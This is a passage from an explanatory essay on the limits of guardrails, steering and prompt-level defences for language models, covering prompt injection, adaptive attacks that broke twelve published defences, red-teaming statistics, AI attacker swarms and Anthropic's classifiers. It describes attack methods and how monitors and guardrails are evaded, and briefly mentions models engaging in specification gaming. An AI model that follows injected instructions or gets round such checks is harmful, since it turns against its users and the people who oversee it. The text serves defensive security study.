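# The limits of guardrails and steering in securing language models, and the system-level defences built around them

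## Behaviour-level and system-level defences, and what counts as a guarantee

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots run on these models, and so do agents, which act through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Once a model has tools, its output can delete a file or pay a bill. The people who secure it must then keep it both from giving users dangerous help and from doing damage through its tools.

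Developers secure language models in two ways. Behaviour-level defences, such as safety training, make a model less likely to produce a bad output or action. System-level defences limit what the model can reach, whatever it outputs, and ordinary software or staff outside the model enforce those limits. Developers combine the two, but they cannot honestly make the same claims about both.

### One assistant, three dangers

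An assistant that reads its user's email and can send messages in the user's name, much like the one in Schneier's essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), can do harm in at least three ways.

The attacker may be an authorised user who wants to harm other people. For example, he asks for a phishing message that will fool his colleagues, the assistant refuses, and he rewords the request until it complies. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids.

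An outsider may also hijack the assistant. For example, a stranger might send the user an email that includes an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instruction and sends the invoices. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text that a model reads turn it against its user. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish it from a jailbreak by what the attacker achieves. A jailbreak makes a model violate its safety policies, while prompt injection makes a model or application treat the attacker's content as instructions. In practice the terms overlap. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call prompt injection "direct" when the end user is the attacker and "indirect"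 when the attacker supplies outside material that the agent processes, as the stranger does here.

An assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, a user writes "clear my backlog before Friday", and the assistant cancels two meetings and sends a client a half-finished quote. Chhabra and colleagues point out that a badly worded request or the slow drift of a long conversation can have this effect. The US standards agency NIST counts such harm as a security problem. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists it beside hostile data and planted backdoors, and gives the example of models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose. In announcing the request, NIST described models whose actions harm security "even in the absence of adversarial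 inputs".

Distinguishing the three matters because a defence against one can be useless against another. A filter that searches incoming mail for hidden instructions does not stop the phishing request or the cancelled meetings, and verifying the user's identity offers no protection against the stranger, who never logs in. How serious each problem is depends on what the developer has connected to the model. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

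### Where each defence acts

| Defence | Level | Where it acts | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Behaviour | The model's weights, before release | Makes a refusal of the phishing request more likely |
| System prompt | Behaviour | Text that the developer places ahead of the conversation | Tells the model never to forward invoices outside the company |
| Guardrail model | Behaviour | A separate classifier on the text going in, the text coming out, or both | Blocks an email or a draft that it scores as harmful |
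| Steering | Behaviour | The model's internal activations while it runs | Strengthens a trait, such as a tendency to refuse |
| Tool permissions | System | The call from the model to a tool | Let the send tool accept only addresses in the contact list |
| Sandbox | System | The files, network and processes that the program can reach | Keeps the assistant out of everything except the mailbox |
| Monitoring | System | The record of what the agent does | Alerts staff when forty messages leave in a minute |
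| Account checks | System | The door to the service | Limit some functions to customers whose identity staff have verified |

A jailbreaker usually meets several of these defences in a row. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. Stacking layers therefore helps, but every guardrail also blocks some harmless requests, and the survey measures that share as the false positive rate. A developer who makes the guardrail stricter will eventually block some users' ordinary email.

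Sources differ on where behaviour-level defences end and system-level defences begin. NIST sorts controls into model-level, system-level and human oversight, and puts prompt engineering in the system-level group, alongside restrictions on tools. This grouping is useful for listing what an application's developer can change, but less useful for judging what a control can guarantee. A model may not follow its system prompt, whereas a send tool with a fixed address list can send only to those addresses. Monitoring can also belong to either level. A counter that stops the fortieth message is ordinary software, but a second language model that reads the logs has an error rate, as a guardrail does.

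### A measured rate and a guarantee

Suppose the developer of the email assistant says that the guardrail blocks 99% of test attacks and that the process reading the mail cannot open a network connection.

A 99% block rate describes how a defence performed on a test set. The remaining 1% is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. If an attacker sends a hundred hostile emails and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that the emails resemble the test attacks and that the attacker learns nothing from failures. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it works.

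Wang and colleagues give a formula for what a jailbreaker is after, and it makes the gap plain:

$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \mathrm{True}\right]$$

Here P is a prompt, R the model's response, G the harmful goal, and JUDGE a classifier that decides whether R meets G. The supremum ("sup") is taken over every possible prompt, so the expression is in effect the success probability of the best possible attack. An attack success rate is an average over the prompts that testers tried, so the supremum can be high even when that rate is low.

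A guarantee is a statement that holds for every input that an attacker within stated limits can send, including inputs no tester has thought of. For example, "This process cannot open a network connection" is a guarantee if the code enforcing it is correct. An attacker cannot get around it by rewording an email, because the enforcing code does not use the email's text as input.

A guarantee can be probabilistic. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the example of a four-letter password. If the system picks one at random from the 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities and allows ten guesses, an attacker has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of getting in, whichever ten he chooses. This guarantee depends on the random choice and the limit on guesses. Without that limit, an attacker making a million guesses a second would find the password in less than half a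 second. Nobody has a comparable count of the emails that would slip past a guardrail model, so its 1% figure does not provide the same kind of guarantee.

Security engineers argued about testing in these terms long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers, an early form of red-teaming. Anderson wrote that when such a team fails, the most anyone can say is that the security state of the system is unknown. That may be a little harsh as a general view of measurement, since a low attack success rate against capable testers is some evidence of security, though it doesn't set an upper limit on how often other attacks will succeed.

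*Trident* (2026) presents an agent design whose guarantee is a theorem called authority confinement: at every step, the agent can make only calls that a fixed root policy allows. If the root policy for the email assistant permits messages only to the user's contacts, no email can cause it to message anyone else, and a one-off approval by the user does not lift that limit. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the monitor sees every call, that the tool descriptions are accurate, and that nobody alters the root policy. If any of these assumptions fails, the guarantee may fail too. The theorem also does not establish whether the user wanted a particular message sent to a contact.

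A guarantee typically covers only what it names. For example, a process without network access may still be able to delete a whole mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" could create false confidence in the system around them. The real objective was to prevent all unauthorised use, which they thought was hard to prove because someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

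### Least privilege, the reference monitor and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder had no method for building flawless systems, so they offered design principles. One of these, least privilege, gives a program only the access its task needs. An assistant writing a morning summary needs to read mail but not send it. Without the send tool, the stranger's email can still distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant send out the invoices. The rule also limits the harm from a misread request, where no attacker is involved. It can't remove access that the task requires, so an assistant that answers mail must still be able to send it.

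Someone or something has to enforce the rule. Anderson's report proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by every program against a list of what that program may do. The list amounts to a table, with programs and users down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
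- the system invokes it on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

The current US catalogue of security controls includes the same requirements, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. They are hard to meet. Anderson faulted a commercial operating system of the day because it ran much of its own code with the checks suspended and because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too big for anyone to verify. In the email assistant, a check built into the send tool fails the second requirement if the assistant can also send mail from a shell.

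A monitor that checks every request can still approve one it should refuse. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turned customers' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

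Every check had worked, but Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. A program that uses its authority for someone not entitled to it is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have written its statistics with its own token and the debugging output with one that the customer supplied. The customer had no token for the bills, so the debugging output could not have overwritten them.

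The hijacked email assistant is in the compiler's position because it has the user's authority to send mail but takes direction from a stranger. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents at the edge of their sandbox, describes an injected agent in Hardy's terms, as one that serves the attacker while staying within the authority the sandbox granted. A sandbox that lets the assistant send mail will also let it send the attacker's mail. To block that mail, the monitor must identify on whose behalf the assistant is sending it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that checking every access requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.

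### Why a model cannot be its own reference monitor

The obvious shortcut is to have the model do the checking. It already processes all the input and can often detect a suspicious email, and the developer can use the system prompt to tell it to ignore any instructions in emails.

The problem is that the system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not internally distinguish between data and instructions. He agrees that developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the email. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has at best a learned tendency to respect them.

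Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this where developers use them, because the developer fixes the structure of the query first and the database then treats whatever the visitor types as a plain value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell commands from values, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". There may be no fix for it equivalent to the one Hardy could make to his compiler.

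Rules written in a prompt also fall short of Anderson's requirements, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they meet none of them. For example, nothing forces the model to apply the rule against forwarding invoices each time, and in a long session the software may drop the rule when it condenses the conversation. The stranger's email is part of the same input and can contain text that argues against the rule. Anderson thought a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to analyse and test, and large models have billions of parameters.

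Adding a second model as a guard does not change this, because the guard reads the same hostile text and attackers can target it too. Noticing the attack is not enough either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models carried out an instruction after stating that it was forged, while others stopped. Only something outside the shared text can ensure that the action is blocked once the model recognises the forgery.

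Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences inside the model's own channel offer no guarantee, for structural reasons, but they do not claim that such defences always fail. Some of them limit the success rate of attackers who do not adapt.

Enforcement from outside the model also has gaps. It depends on someone labelling the sources of text correctly, and if the user pastes a stranger's message into his own request, that text will be mislabelled. It also governs actions, while some harms consist of text. Narisetty and colleagues call harm through actions an authorisation failure and harm through text a content failure. The phishing message from the first example is a content failure. If the assistant writes it, the user can copy it into any other mail program, so no permission on the send tool will stop him. Account checks may keep him out, but once he is in, the developer has to rely mostly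 on training and guardrails, with their error rates.

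## Twelve published defences attacked again by people who adapted to them

Designers of guardrails and safety training usually publish low error rates, but many measured those rates with attacks that other researchers had written earlier, against other models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences again, adapting the attack to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the criticism came largely from within the industry.

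### What the defences do

Some of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted passages from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, searches automatically for prompt text that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones.

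Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guardrail models. Model Armor is proprietary, and the others are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON each depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and flags the text as an injection if the model doesn't return the key. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request to summarise the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON treats the material as the cause, because the user's request was present in only one run. The paper's title calls MELON a "provable defense", but the reasoning holds only if the attacker's text has the same effect in both runs.

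### The benchmarks and the attackers

HarmBench is a set of requests for help in harming the public, for example by building weapons or writing phishing emails. Researchers use it to test defences against jailbreaks.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection in agents. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack, and pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). In one combination, the user asks who else is coming to an event, and text planted in the calendar entry is meant to make the agent email a stranger. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the email was sent. AgentDojo also includes prewritten attack texts. A test that uses only these is static, because the texts don't change in response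 to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used 80 combinations and left out the bank. For StruQ and Data Sentinel, they used simpler test sets without tools, as the original papers had.

Their attackers all worked in a loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and try again.

- The gradient attacker calculates from the model's internal values which changes of token would make the wanted output likelier. It needs access to those values, and Nasr and colleagues still found it unreliable. Hofer and colleagues later saw the same weakness on a small open model, where a gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time and a search by language model 45.2%.
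- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights the researchers kept updating, so that it produced more of what had worked.
- The search attacker is a language model that rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

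For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand. The tests differed between defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank them.

### What happened to the twelve

On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. It evaded Data Sentinel every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

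Of the four guardrail models, PIGuard did best but still let through 71% of attacks, while the other three let through 90% or more. A search with no information about MELON's design got past it in 76% of attacks. When the researchers gave the attacker details of the design, it found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

These figures depend a good deal on the underlying model. The table gives AgentDojo results for two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

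| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
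| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini the static attack succeeded 0% of the time in every row, including the row with no defence. A designer who tested a defence using only that attack on that model could have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search attack broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Some defences in the table did reduce the attack success rate. Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini but made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard lowered the rate on both models, but the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro then completed barely half as many of its ordinary tasks.

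Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search attack in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The human success rates are quite different when calculated per submission. In the competition's MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, yet participants produced 69 successful injections against the defence. A developer could accurately advertise the low percentage without disclosing how many attacks succeeded.

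### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Testing a defence on attacks similar to those it was tuned on mostly shows whether the tuning worked. In many uses of machine learning, a system that handles familiar cases well is still useful, but attackers look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues write that the defences that look almost perfect on published test sets often turn out to be the ones that new attacks break most easily. They compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection. Training helped only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against attacks of the same type.

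Adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones partly because they get more attempts. A static attack gets one text, while the search got up to 800. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, shows how little a first attempt measures. Across its 21 scenarios, an attacking model that could adapt succeeded only 0–1% of the time on its first turn.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a 2026 paper on a newer defence, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues had. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done best on static tests, failed against as many as 50% of adaptive attacks. According to the paper, part of the problem is that some defences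 judge each piece of retrieved text by itself and never check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task.

Measured attack success rates can be too high as well as too low. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers, and to 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem during training, when their attacker raised its score without really beating StruQ. Such errors are one reason to prefer AgentDojo's method of checking whether the email was sent.

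### What a thousand failed attacks establish

Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence robust; it can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Even if attackers don't adapt to the defence, a test in which no attack succeeds is weak statistical evidence of robustness.

Suppose that testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail. If each attack has probability p of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where the two are equal:

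$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

If n attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, about 2.996, rounded up.

The true rate may be far below 0.3%, or zero. But after 1,000 failed attacks, testers still can't exclude a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success, testers would need to show that the rate is below about 0.001%, which takes roughly 300,000 failed attacks in a row.

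Repeated attempts may not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts really differ. Sending the same text 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. The success rate can also vary between targets, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each prompt its own probability. In the extreme case where 0.3% of scenarios always break and the rest never do, an attacker stuck with one randomly chosen scenario has a 0.3% chance of success, however many times he tries.

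A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the testers' collection. Suppose one text in a billion gets past a guardrail every time. A thousand random draws will almost certainly miss it, and the 0.3% bound will be correct for random draws. But an attacker who finds that text by searching will succeed on every attempt. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the supremum is 1 while the average is one in a billion. More testing of the same kind makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't change the supremum. MetaSecAlign's designers could have run ten times as many static attacks to get a more precise figure near 2%, and the search attack would still have reached 96%.

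A Google DeepMind experiment from November 2026 allows the same comparison with real numbers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent carry out a specific, usually harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of their best attempts. The researchers switched off the protections outside the model, so they measured the model's own resistance.

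Against swarms built on three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon held out in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. That makes 15,000 failures for each swarm, and the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02% per attempt. At 0.02%, a fresh series of 150 attempts per scenario should break about three scenarios in 100. When the researchers built the swarm on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it broke 13 within 150 attempts and 34 within the full budget of 320. The attempts weren't independent, so nobody should have applied the rule in the first place, but a developer looking at 15,000 failures might well be tempted to. (In a separate analysis one of the weaker swarms did get through about 1% of the time, so even the perfect score was a little fragile.)

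*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive AI attacker to test nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary application code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That count alone is no better evidence than the one for Gemini 4 Argon, but here an engineer can also read the code and work out which answers it blocks. A filter that looks for the exact text of a password will block that text whatever the prompt was. Whether it also blocks a disguised version depends on how the filter is written, and testing alone won't settle that.

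### How realistic the attacker is

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed plenty of computing power, and said they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. When they attacked guardrail models, the search attacker received the guardrail's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends an assistant a single malicious email doesn't see that score, and may never learn whether the message arrived.

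The query budgets mattered less than their size suggests. The median number of queries in successful searches ranged from 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro to 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who can test attacks on the target, or on a good copy of it, could make that many.

Attackers can succeed by first practising on a copy of their target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model of the same name, which OpenAI built and used against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The model tested its messages in a simulation, then got the live agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item for resale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

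The copy has to be close to the original, though, and an attacker without access to a model about as robust as the target is at a real disadvantage. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which none of the selected attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models.

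That competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, well above what ordinary attackers would achieve. "Upper bound" seems to me too strong a term for any measured rate, given what stronger attackers have done since.

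 Successes also kept arriving at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

Nasr and colleagues grant that guardrail models have practical value, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Attackers who paste old jailbreaks from forums are much more common than research teams with 800 queries. The twelve defences leave out some stronger ones, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers also skipped designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the team's attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

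### AI systems as red-teamers, and what red-teaming is good for

The advantage people had over software in 2025 did not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's attacking model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios taken from the public competition, against 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. AI systems can also improve the attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models and for another purpose.

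Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn against each other. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. This resembles the training with fresh attacks that had worked for image classifiers, and it brought large gains. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts at one class of attack, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

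How robust GPT-5.6 looks still depends on the test. OpenAI reports that it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. On sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, though scoring errors account for some of the recorded failures. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

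Google's models have improved as well. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood the strongest swarm at its full budget in 1% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon withstood it in 66%. The newer model is much harder to attack, which is useful even without a guarantee of security. The researchers still advise against relying only on the model's own resistance.

Red-teaming is most conclusive when an attack succeeds, because this proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can then fix it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses an automated attacker to look for flaws in the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, so that the company can patch them before criminals use them.

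The competition is also useful for comparing models. If the same people attack 13 models under the same rules and one fails 17 times as often as another, a buyer learns which of the two resisted those attacks better, even though neither rate predicts what a determined attacker would achieve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the competition, argues this in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, and adds that the attacks people invent can be used to improve tests. Those tests quickly become outdated. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models, including the model that the swarm broke in a third of its scenarios.

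## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surrounds its stronger models with guardrail models called Constitutional Classifiers. Nasr and colleagues did not include these in their twelve defences. Anthropic first built them for the narrow purpose of keeping users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant above all to prevent universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain.

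*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) bases this target on what an amateur would need. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur can't check whether an answer is correct, so he needs a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, not just one. This aim is more modest than blocking every jailbreak, so the classifiers can pass Anthropic's tests even if attackers extract some forbidden information.

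### The 2025 system

The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. On chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The list includes allowed content because classifiers trained only on forbidden content refuse too many harmless questions on related subjects.

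Language models then turn the list into training data. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but has not trained to refuse, writes questions for each category and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent further attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new data.

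Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data, one to check the user's prompts and one to check the model's answers. The input classifier learns to block forbidden requests. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier might not detect forbidden content in a coded answer.

The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. Chatbots show users each piece of text as it appears, so a classifier that waited for the end of the answer would either delay everything or act too late. After every token, this one estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer there. For an answer made up of tokens t₁ to t_T, with a label y that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

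$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum adds a penalty at every position T′, and this penalty grows as the classifier's estimate from the first T′ tokens moves away from the true label. The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the classifier close to a normal language model.

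To test the idea, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of technical details that a useful answer would contain. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The best participant got six answered with about as much detail as such a model would give.

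One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The prototype that withstood these attacks also refused substantially more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second pair of classifiers that needed less compute. This pair raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on jailbreaks held out of the classifiers' training data, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. So in 2025 the best evidence of robustness came from a different system than the evidence that added refusals and compute could be kept tolerable.

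### Reading the answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in its own further testing. The input classifier checked only the prompt, and it missed some harmful content that was scattered through harmless material. The output classifier checked only the answer, and it missed some harmful answers that looked innocent without the prompt.

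Disguises of this kind make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An amateur who relied on the first attack would get many wrong answers without knowing which ones were wrong. But the difference between the two scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

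The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It first reads the prompt alone and then rereads the exchange as each new batch of tokens arrives. It needed no special training because the researchers let the input classifier keep reading into the answer. The change increased the compute the safeguards used by about 50%, because a fairly large classifier now also had to read the answers, which a smaller one had read before.

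### A cheap first look

A two-stage cascade reduces the compute needed to classify exchanges. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger and more accurate one. The small classifier can flag too many exchanges because flagging alone does not block them. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read every exchange.

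Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's own activations. These are the numbers that a model computes in each of its layers on the way to the next token. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x₁ to x_t are the tokens so far, and ψ_t is the activations from all the layers at token t, joined end to end into one list. W holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds good values for W and b.

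The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that would be about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one of them turns to weapons. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm, although there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't set it off, and they weighted each position in the training loss by

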